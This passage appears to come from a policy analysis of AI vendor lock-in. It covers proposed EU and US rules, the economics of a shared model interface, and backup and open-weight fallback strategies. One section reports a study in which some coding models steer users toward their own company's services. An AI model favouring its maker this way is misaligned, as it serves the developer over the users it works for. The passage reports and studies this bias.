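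The proposal would sort cloud services into four "assurance levels", with an outside assessment required for the higher ones. A public body would assess its own risks and then have to buy services at the level its assessment indicated. According to the abstract in Legal Theory Blog's *Paziuk on Public Authority under the EU Cloud and AI Act* (2026), the proposal expressly addresses foreign access to data, disruption of service and dependence on a vendor. The Data Act handles these risks least well.

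In the abstract, Andrii Paziuk objects that the proposal treats a public body mainly as a purchaser of qualified services and gives too little attention to whether that body can carry out its own legal duties. A welfare office could buy from a provider at the highest level and still be unable to pay benefits if that provider failed. In *The Cloud and AI Development Act Proposal*, Irion and Warso (2026) expect the rules to preserve the status quo more than they help public buyers build up an open and interoperable European alternative, partly because the proposal treats dependence on foreign clouds as an information security problem. Both criticisms apply to AI models, since a secure provider with no tested replacement is still a sole source.

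### Equal treatment for a model's customers

The most detailed American proposal is *AI Neutrality* (Ramzanali and Rajan, 2026), a blueprint from Vanderbilt University. Its draft statute would forbid unjust or unreasonable discrimination between similar customers of a foundation model in price, speed, usage limits, reliability and access to new versions. The ban would also apply when a developer favors its own products or companies it has invested in, so OpenAI could not give a legal start-up it partly owns better service than that start-up's rivals. The wording follows the 1934 law that regulates American telephone companies.

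The draft has no size threshold and would apply to anyone who offers a foundation model across state lines. An earlier bill, the American Innovation and Choice Online Act, would have covered only platforms that regulators designated. The Vanderbilt draft would also:

- forbid fees for switching to another model or using several at once
- forbid developers from using a customer's confidential business information to compete with it
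- forbid them from favouring their affiliates when computing power is short
- forbid bundles of a model with a product that the model does not need
- require them to publish their prices and their policies on refusing and prioritising customers

Developers could still offer different tiers of service at different prices, refuse companies that a foreign adversary controls, obey court orders and respond to security threats. Ramzanali and Rajan would prefer Congress to enact the rule. They think the Federal Trade Commission could try to impose it under existing powers but would face a lawsuit.

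Ramzanali and Rajan's main example is Windsurf, a start-up that sold a coding agent and let users choose among models from several developers. In spring 2025, OpenAI was in talks to buy Windsurf for about $3 billion. Anthropic then gave Windsurf less than a week's notice that it would end its direct access to certain Claude models. Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic, said that "it would be odd for us to be selling Claude to OpenAI". Some of Windsurf's users left for competitors. Ramzanali and Rajan write that the draft statute would have barred Anthropic from cutting off Windsurf in this way.

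Windsurf's software could already work with many models, as an interface mandate would allow, but the company still lost customers because they wanted Claude. A neutrality rule would have helped Windsurf where a common message format would not.

A neutrality rule would not have helped a hospital that needed another model the weekend Anthropic withdrew Fable 5. Anthropic withdrew the model from everyone at once, so it treated its customers equally, and the draft statute would in any case have allowed it to obey the government. The draft would also leave Anthropic free to exclude Chinese-owned firms, as it did in 2025.

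A neutrality rule protects customers from favouritism by their current supplier, whereas a rule requiring interchangeable interfaces makes it easier to leave. The two overlap in places, such as the ban on switching fees. Claude Code can use the allowance in a Claude subscription, while independent coding agents usually have to pay the API price. A court might find this discriminatory under a neutrality rule, but an interface rule would not address it. Read literally, the ban on bundles could also threaten subscriptions that combine a model with a coding tool.

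### Open protocols and portable memory

In *Protocols and Power* (2025), Isobel Moure, O'Reilly and Strauss worry less about access to models than about "context", the accumulated conversations, files and preferences that make an assistant useful. They think that models are becoming commodities and that companies will use context to lock customers in. They want the law to keep context portable, with Anthropic's Model Context Protocol as the common interface.

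The proposal would require large platforms that the EU already designates as gatekeepers, and all major model developers that control users' memory, to give approved outside developers free access to a user's data, with the user's permission. This would cover what the user supplied, what the service observed, and inferences that materially shape the user's experience, including an assistant's memory. Authorised applications would also be able to act through the interfaces that provide this access, for example by sending an email.

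When Moure and colleagues published their brief in August 2025, OpenAI did not let developers retrieve a user's ChatGPT memories, even with the user's consent. The brief proposes standardising how applications store and share memories, with built-in security and consent rules. If companies still refused, regulators could treat forcing users to take an assistant together with its own memory store as illegal tying. The brief also proposes limits on how companies use shared data, such as a barrier between intimate conversations and advertising.

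The proposed design draws on open banking and on the UK's Smart Data scheme, which extends the idea to other industries. The UK has gone further than the EU in one respect, because its Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 lets ministers require companies in a chosen sector to share customer data through standard interfaces. Such rules could perhaps cover a customer's stored conversations with an AI model, but they would not make one model a substitute for another.

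Moure and colleagues argue that portable context makes models more interchangeable. This is partly right, since a hospital that can take its agent's records to a new supplier has less to rebuild. Goyal and Ray found that records with fixed fields carried over between models much better than free-form notes, which suggests that the standard should specify fixed fields. The proposal would not cover the model's own interface, however. Moure and colleagues also concede that open protocols do not guarantee competition. Email and the web both run on open protocols, yet Google came to dominate email and browsers.

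### Public contracts as leverage

*Why AI Sovereignty Depends on Interoperability Standards* (Donahoe and Komaitis, 2026) is written for governments that are wealthy enough to regulate AI but too small to build frontier models. Donahoe and Komaitis argue that these countries need control over how the parts of an AI system connect more than they need to own every part. They consider a government dependent on its provider if it cannot move its health or welfare systems to another at a reasonable cost.

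One proposal would have governments use public contracts to require open interfaces, modular designs and portable systems from any company that sells them AI. Countries too small to impose such terms alone would agree on common standards and present developers with a larger joint market. Governments would also help write the standards, set rules for logging, evaluation and human oversight, keep fine-tuning data in formats that suit any model, and pay for open-source software that connects models with other systems.

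This proposal comes closest of the three to an interface mandate, but it does not define its most important term, "open interface". Under the Data Act's meaning, a developer with its own well-documented format would comply. A contract could instead name a specification, list the features it must include and require an error for anything unsupported. Publicly funded connecting software would help governments whose suppliers did not share a format, but like any gateway it would be another single point of failure.

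The table compares these rules and proposals with the four levels of interchangeability. None yet clearly requires developers to use a shared message format. DORA and the Pentagon's call for two sources come closest to requiring a tested replacement, and both put the duty on buyers.

| Rule or proposal | Status in December 2026 | Message format | Features | Behaviour | Approval for use |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
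| EU Data Act | In force, coverage of model APIs likely but unsettled | Documented interface, common one only if the Commission adopts a standard | Only through such a standard | No duty for hosted models | Extra transition time |
| DORA | In force for EU financial firms | None | None | Customer must test its exit plan | Customer must identify alternatives in advance |
| White House procurement memo | Issued April 2025, excludes national security systems | Left to each contract | Data and model portability, left to each contract | None | None |
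| Pentagon call for two sources | Announced November 2025, aimed at defence programmes | None | Second source must meet the requirement | Second source must meet the requirement | Both sources qualified |
| Cloud and AI Development Act | Proposed June 2026 | No common model interface | None | None | Provider's assurance level, not the model's performance |
| AI neutrality statute | Proposed January 2026 | None | Equal access to one developer's features | None | None |
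| Open protocols and portable memory | Proposed August 2025 | For tools and data, not for the model | Portable memory | None | Approval of outside developers only |
| Open interfaces in public contracts | Proposed February 2026 | Yes, but undefined | Modular and portable systems | Rules on evaluation and logging | None |

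## What would a mandate gain and cost, compared with the alternatives?

No law yet requires AI developers to share a message format, so nobody can measure the effects of one. But economists have studied product compatibility for decades, and most arguments about an AI mandate are versions of arguments from that research.

### Cheaper models and easier entry

The main economic case for a mandate comes from Farrell and Klemperer. A dominant company can often earn more by keeping its product incompatible with its rivals', even when this is inefficient, so companies probably choose incompatibility too often. Farrell and Klemperer therefore favour thoughtfully designed policies that promote compatibility.

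How much an AI buyer would gain depends on how much of its switching cost comes from the format. Suppose a bank would have to spend $1 million to switch developers, with $100,000 for a new connection and $900,000 for testing, prompts and staff training. A shared format would lower the premium its current developer can charge from almost $1 million to about $900,000, a small improvement in the bank's bargaining position.

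Competition for new customers may already provide some of the benefits of a mandate. Farrell and Klemperer point out that it can be fiercer than competition between makers of compatible products. AI prices seem to fit this. *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (Du, 2026) documents a roughly 600-fold fall in token prices since 2020. Market concentration, measured as the sum of squared market shares, fell from 4,558 to 2,086 in three years without any mandate.

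Ramp's October data put the same index much higher, at about 4,900, probably because the two sources cover different buyers. Du relies partly on data from OpenRouter, whose customers can easily switch developers. *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (2026) predicts that companies with validated integrations will switch more slowly. The customers who most need help leaving therefore have switching costs that come mainly from validation, and a shared format would not remove those costs.

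Customers often stay with a model even when switching is easy. *Demand for LLMs* (2025) examined three model releases on OpenRouter and found that customers adopted the better models within weeks, yet demand for existing models persisted. The customers who stayed may be satisfied with the old model or unwilling to test a new one, but the format doesn't keep them there. A large enough price difference can still lead customers to switch. According to *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1*, the start-up Lindy reportedly moved all its traffic from Claude to DeepSeek.

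A mandate would probably do little for new model developers, because they can already copy a popular format. It is harder for them to compete with the experience customers have gained with their current model. *The Economics of AI Foundation Models* (2025) examines whether that experience lowers the cost of adapting only to models from the same family, or to other models as well. If it helps only within one family, the established developer keeps its advantage even if competitors use the same format.

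Companies that build products on top of models might benefit more. *The Inference Bottleneck* (2026) models a developer that sells its model to firms competing with its own products. The developer may have reason to hold those firms back by means other than price, such as worse service, but less so if they can easily switch to another model. The ability to switch protects them less if their users insist on one model, as some of Windsurf's did with Claude.

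### Who would choose the format?

*Four Paths to Compatibility* (Farrell and Simcoe, 2011) describes four ways industries can reach compatibility. Rival formats can compete until one wins, companies can negotiate in a standards body, everyone can follow a leader or a large customer, or users can rely on converters. All four are happening in AI. Several formats compete, Open Responses has a steering committee, newer developers copy the leaders, and gateways convert between formats.

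Farrell and Simcoe describe the choice of a standard as a game between two companies. Each earns *B* if they use different formats and *C* if they use the same one, plus a bonus *D* if the shared format is the one it prefers. With invented values of *B* = 10, *C* = 12 and *D* = 5, the company whose format wins earns 17 and the other earns 12, so both do better than they would with different formats. Easy translation between formats reduces what companies lose by using different ones. If it raises *B* to 11.8, the losing company gains only 0.2 from a common format, and the main effect of a mandate is to decide who gets the bonus.

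A mandate would probably favor OpenAI, because the existing draft standards start from its format. OpenAI could design a new feature and the standard field for it together, while its rivals would have to adapt afterwards. An independent body in charge of the standard could reduce this advantage, though OpenAI would still have the most experience with the format.

A standard can also outlive its usefulness. In *Standardization, Compatibility, and Innovation*, Farrell and Saloner (1985) found that an industry can get stuck with an old standard when a better one exists if its companies are unsure what the others want, but not if they have the same preferences and know it. AI developers do not seem stuck at present. OpenAI moved its customers towards Responses, and Google changed its default interface, without needing a rival's agreement. If a law named one format, such changes would require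 that agreement, and possibly an amendment to the law.

Mobile phones provide some evidence. The European Union required a single standard for second-generation networks, while the United States let several compete. Cabral and Salant (2014), in *Evolving technologies and standards regulation*, argue that a single standard reduces spending on research, because a company that improves the shared technology also helps its rivals, so two incompatible standards may be "a necessary evil". *The Evolution of Markets Under Entry and Standards Regulation* found that setting a single standard sped up the spread of analogue phones but not digital ones. It suggests that competition between digital systems produced enough technical progress to cancel out the advantages of a common network.

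This objection applies less strongly to a message format than to a phone standard. A phone standard fixes the radio technology, where companies do much of their research, while a message format fixes very little of what makes a model good. The objection becomes stronger if a mandate also covers caching, memory or the tools that developers run, which are the features where a common standard would help customers most.

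In *The Role of Standards in Enabling the AI Stack*, law professor Yoo (2026) would leave standards voluntary, so that users could decide which approach should prevail and standards could change with the technology. He also doubts that one standard could cover uses as different as driving, health care and finance. His example is an IEEE standard for automated vehicles, which concentrates on seven common driving scenarios. It lists 23 attributes that an inspector can verify and six that only real-world use can demonstrate.

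A similar standard for clinical AI would help a hospital more than a common message format would. Yoo's components of a good standard include performance requirements, validation methods, protection against attacks and an acceptable level of risk. A hospital must settle all of these before it can rely on a replacement model, and each hospital now has to do so for itself.

A serious weakness of voluntary standards is that the companies with the most customers have the least reason to join. Farrell and Simcoe note that such companies tend to favour designs that preserve switching costs, while newcomers push to reduce them. Anthropic and Google are not on Open Responses' list of backers, which fits this pattern, although both may also have technical reasons. Yoo accepts that industry can capture a voluntary process, but replies that it can capture government rules too. This is fair, but a government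 can at least compel the leading companies to take part. A large public buyer could achieve some of the same effect through its contracts, without fixing a format in law.

### Will AI translators make a mandate unnecessary?

Marro and Torr (2026), in *LLM Agents Are the Antidote to Walled Gardens*, argue that AI agents make interoperability "effectively unavoidable". An agent can read the documentation for two services, work out which fields correspond and write code to convert data between them. If a service offers no interface, the agent can use its website as a person would. On WebArena, a test of tasks on websites, the best agents' success rate rose from 8.87% in March 2023 to 71.6% in January 2026, close to the human score of 78.24%.

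Marro and Torr are right about message formats, which free software and coding agents already translate. But their argument is about exchanging data between services, and a hospital that translated its requests for a new model would still need to requalify that model.

Marro and Torr acknowledge that translation by agents also has risks. An agent can match the wrong fields or leave some out, corrupting data without any error message. A hospital should have its translation code written and tested in advance, because the agent that would write it in an emergency might run on the model that has just failed.

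Marro and Torr consider the view that governments should simply require open interfaces. They reply that rules come slowly, that AI agents can help users now, and that technical solutions still need legal support. The long delay in British open banking supports their point about speed. But an agent that translates between formats can only convert data it can access, so it cannot recover encrypted reasoning or the contents of an account that a developer has closed. Rights to data and continued access would therefore remain useful even if AI made every format easy to translate.

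### Lock-in can move to other layers

Marro and Torr concede that AI translators may move lock-in from interfaces to models and agent software. This could happen, for example, through the code that models write. *Do LLMs Favor Their Providers?* tested 13 models on 20 kinds of programming task, such as storing files or translating text, for which several companies offer suitable services. Ten of the models each had ties to one of those companies, while three, from DeepSeek, Mistral and xAI, did not. The researchers measured how much more often each of the ten chose its own company's services than the three independent models did.

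When the models wrote single pieces of code, six of the ten favoured their own company to a statistically significant degree. The largest gap was 18.8 percentage points, for Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, and it grew to 39.2 points when the model worked as an agent and wrote a ten-file project. Early choices also carried over into later files. When Gemini 2.5 Flash picked a Google service in the first file, it chose Google about 90% of the time in four later files for largely unrelated jobs.

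The study does not show that any company intended this, and it did not measure what it would cost to undo the choices. It also tested no models from Anthropic, which leads in business spending. But it identifies a kind of lock-in that a standard model interface would not prevent. A clinic could replace Gemini with another model in a day and then find that its storage, login system and translation still depended on Google. Listing the alternatives in the prompt did not reliably reduce the bias, but leaving the company's own services off the list did. Customers can therefore protect themselves by telling the agent which services to use and checking the code.

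A company that writes its own software with AI depends less on vendors of business software and more on providers of models and cloud services. *The Buy-or-Build Decision, Revisited* (2026) considers the second dependence less binding, because several providers offer comparable capabilities and the company's code stays portable. This is probably true of companies that watch which services their code uses. The bias towards providers' own services suggests that other companies' code may be less portable than they think.

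Gateways could also lock customers in. In August 2026, the payments company Stripe agreed to buy the gateway OpenRouter, according to Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026). A gateway that handles a company's billing, usage limits and records may be hard to leave even if every model behind it accepts the same messages. A mandate on model developers would not cover gateways, but a law could require them to let customers export their records and settings.

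Pyzyk (2026), in *The US Is Fighting for Control of AI*, expects the important chokepoint to be the protocols that different organisations' agents use to identify themselves and do business. He compares these protocols to the internet's system of names and addresses, which the US government once controlled. If he is right, a mandate for model interfaces would standardise a layer that is losing importance. His forecast is uncertain, but it is a good reason not to write a law around how models take requests and return answers today.

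### Leaving a careless developer, or a careful one

Easier switching would help a customer that discovers its model is unsafe. Suppose a hospital finds that its model misses some drug interactions, and expects this to cost $300,000 a year in extra checks and compensation. If leaving would cost $1 million, the hospital will probably stay and complain, and the developer can guess that it will. *Scaling, Lock-In, and Proxy Compliance* (2026) models this problem formally. High switching costs weaken customers' response to the harms they find, so the vendor has less reason to reduce them.

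A mandate would also make it easier for governments to act against a dangerous model. Officials will hesitate to withdraw a model that hospitals cannot replace, but they will hesitate much less if the hospitals have tested alternatives. Those alternatives would also reduce the harm from a mistaken order, which the June directive may have been.

Easier switching could also weaken developers that limit how customers use their models. Anthropic had some bargaining power in its dispute with the Pentagon because the Pentagon needed seven months to leave. If a customer can leave within a day, a developer that refuses to loosen its limits can lose the business to a more permissive rival.

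Which effect is stronger probably depends on who suffers the harm. A hospital suffers when its model makes mistakes, so easier switching should push hospitals towards careful developers. This would protect patients only partly, because they depend on the hospital to notice errors, and some hospitals will care more about price. Easier switching would push a government surveillance agency towards the developer with the fewest limits, because the people it watches do not choose its AI supplier.

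High switching costs are a crude way to enforce limits on how AI models are used. They protect careless developers from losing customers as much as careful ones, and they don't restrain a customer that chose a permissive developer from the start. A law prohibiting certain uses would apply to every developer, however easily customers could switch. Without such a law, though, a mandate would weaken a developer's refusal to allow a use, because the customer could move to another developer more easily.

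### Five ways to prepare

A government that wants to protect critical users has at least five designs to choose from, and it can combine them.

**A format mandate on developers** requires nothing of customers. Developers bear the cost, and even a small clinic that has made no plans can switch more easily. The mandate does not provide a tested replacement, so it cannot keep a service running by itself.

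**Portability duties on deployers**, the organisations that use a model, would require them to keep prompts, records, tool descriptions and test cases in a form they can move to another provider. Public buyers could write similar terms into contracts. *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech* (2026) suggests documented interfaces, exportable logs, continuity plans and credible exit arrangements. It also describes data portability as "largely formal" without compatible formats or affordable transfer, so these duties would work better alongside some standardisation. The most valuable item is probably a set of test cases with agreed answers, which the hospital owns and can use with any model.

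**A qualified second model that staff use regularly** costs much more, because the customer has to repeat its tests whenever either developer retires a model. If each model lasts about a year, as Verint's experience suggests, that means about two rounds of testing a year. Regular use is essential because a contract with a second developer whose model never handles a real request is not much better than the nominal second sources that chip makers once used to satisfy buyers.

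**An open-weight fallback on the user's own machines** protects against the widest range of government and developer decisions, but the user needs the hardware and staff to run it.

**Planned operation without AI** means staff can do the essential work by hand or with older software. Penda's clinics could do this tomorrow, though with more mistakes. It also covers failures that no second model would fix, such as a broken network inside the hospital. But people lose skills they do not use. Marro and Torr cite Lisanne Bainbridge's 1983 observation that people who only monitor an automated system become less able to step in when it fails. A hospital that relies on this plan should practise it, perhaps with one shift a month. Some jobs, such as checking every card payment for fraud, are too fast for people and need simpler software as the fallback.

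| Interruption | Format mandate | Portability duties | Exercised second model | Open-weight fallback | Operation without AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outage of a few hours | No, without a tested backup | No | Yes, unless both fail together | Yes | Yes |
| Order against one developer | Shortens the gap a little | Shortens the gap | Yes | Yes | For as long as staff can cope |
| Order against all American developers | Only if a foreign rival uses the format | Shortens the gap | Only if the second model is foreign or open-weight | Yes, unless using it becomes illegal | For as long as staff can cope |
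| Retirement with notice | A little | Yes | Yes | Yes | Rarely needed |
| Price rise or new terms | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Weak threat |
| Dangerous flaw in the model | Shortens the gap a little | Shortens the gap | Yes, unless the flaw is shared | Yes, unless the flaw is shared | Yes |
| Failure of the user's own network | No | No | No | Only if it runs where staff need it | Yes |

### How good is an open-weight fallback?

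Open-weight models are now good enough to be serious fallbacks. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measured their lag by finding when a public closed model first reached the same score on a common index. On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, matched a score that Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The best American one, Amazon's Ergo, matched a score that Fable 5 had reached 177 days earlier. An American hospital could therefore use its own machines to run a model that scores about as well as the one the government suspended in June.

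Other measurements are less favorable to open models. The research group Epoch AI puts their average lag since January 2026 at four months, but *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, by its researcher Barry, finds a longer lag in cybersecurity. *How far behind are open models?* found a gap of four to six months on public tests and eight to ten months on private ones, whose questions are not available online. A hospital's own cases are more like a private test. Averages can also hide weaknesses on particular tasks. According to Mozilla, when models had to find several facts in a text of a million tokens, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro succeeded 89% of the time and DeepSeek V4-Pro 41%. This could be a problem for a hospital that searches long patient histories.

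A lag of a few months matters less for a fallback than for a main model, because the fallback only has to do a known job acceptably until something better is ready. Hardware and staff are probably bigger obstacles. Mozilla's figures put the best model that runs on a single server ten points below the leader on a general index, and the best that runs on one graphics processor 23 points below. Mozilla's survey of developers found that open models reached production 12 percentage points less often than closed ones. Mozilla, which campaigns for open software, attributes this to poor tools rather than poor models. The survey answers broadly support that explanation, since 27% of developers named infrastructure costs as a challenge and only 17% named performance.

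Running a model locally creates other dependencies. *Open at the Edge, Captured at the Center* (2026) examined llama.cpp, an open-source program for running models on a user's own computer. The conventions of one hub, Hugging Face, had become the usual way to package models, and a few unrelated firms maintained much of the code model developers relied on. Chip makers had also added features that worked only with their own products. These dependencies could make future upgrades harder, but they would not suddenly stop a working copy from running.

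The biggest dispute is about the models' country of origin. Seven of the ten most used models on OpenRouter in August were Chinese and open-weight, according to Mozilla. In November, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House select committee on the Chinese Communist Party warned American companies against relying on them. The committees compared Chinese models to the Huawei and ZTE network equipment that Congress later had to spend $5 billion to remove. They also pointed to new licences that make some large users negotiate separate terms, and to reports that Beijing had considered restricting foreign access to China's most advanced models. Their recommendations include barring Chinese models from federal contract work and sensitive functions in critical infrastructure (Smalley, 2026, *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*).

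Some of these concerns apply less to a fallback. If Beijing restricted access, a hospital would miss future versions but could keep the copy it had already tested. A more serious concern is that a model may behave differently in ways that ordinary tests do not reveal, which a hospital could not rule out with more testing. Keeping the model off the internet would limit data theft but not bad answers. An American hospital would also face a legal risk, because Congress could forbid the fallback before the hospital needed it. Ergo avoids that risk, and by Raschka's measure it is only about three months further behind than Kimi.

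Hospitals elsewhere must weigh the risks of American and Chinese models against each other, or wait for a domestic model. Schoemaker warns that a national model that locks in its users as tightly as a foreign one has merely "changed the flag" on their dependence. Open weights reduce this lock-in because any qualified host can run them.

### An illustrative calculation

Suppose a large company has a 10% chance each year of losing its AI model. Every day without one costs it $1 million, and it needs 180 days to put a replacement into service. These figures are invented, though 180 days was the deadline the Pentagon set and missed. The expected loss is 0.1 × 180 × $1 million, or $18 million a year.

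If connecting the new model takes 20 of the 180 days, a common interface that eliminates this work would cut the gap to 160 days, while a qualified backup might cut it to five.

| Preparation | Average days without a model | Expected loss per year | Expected saving per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 180 | $18 million | None |
| Common interface | 160 | $16 million | $2 million |
| Qualified backup | 5 | $0.5 million | $17.5 million |
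| Qualified backup that is unavailable one time in five | 40 | $4 million | $14 million |

The $17.5 million does not account for the backup's upkeep, but upkeep would have to exceed $15.5 million a year before the common interface became the better choice. Even if the backup also failed one in every five times the main model did, it would save seven times as much as the interface. The $2 million may also be too high, because engineers who can start testing through a gateway on the first day may lose no time to integration.

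A standard interface would still help a company that has a backup, mainly by making the backup cheaper to maintain. If two connections and their updates cost $500,000 a year and the standard halved that, the company would save $250,000 a year, even if it never lost access to a model.

The comparison is different for a small user. A clinic that loses $10,000 a day would save $175,000 a year with a backup and $20,000 with a common interface. If testing and maintaining a second model cost $300,000 a year, the clinic would be better off without one, and a mandate might be its only help. For 5,000 such clinics, the interface would save $100 million a year. That would be a good return if the standard cost about as much as open banking's, which cost more than £150 million over five years.

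But the clinics could also share a backup. If they use the same record system for the same job, its vendor or the health ministry could qualify a second model once and split the $300,000 cost among the clinics, at $60 each. Each clinic would still have to check that the model worked with its own patients and staff, which might cost several thousand dollars more, but it would keep most of the $175,000.
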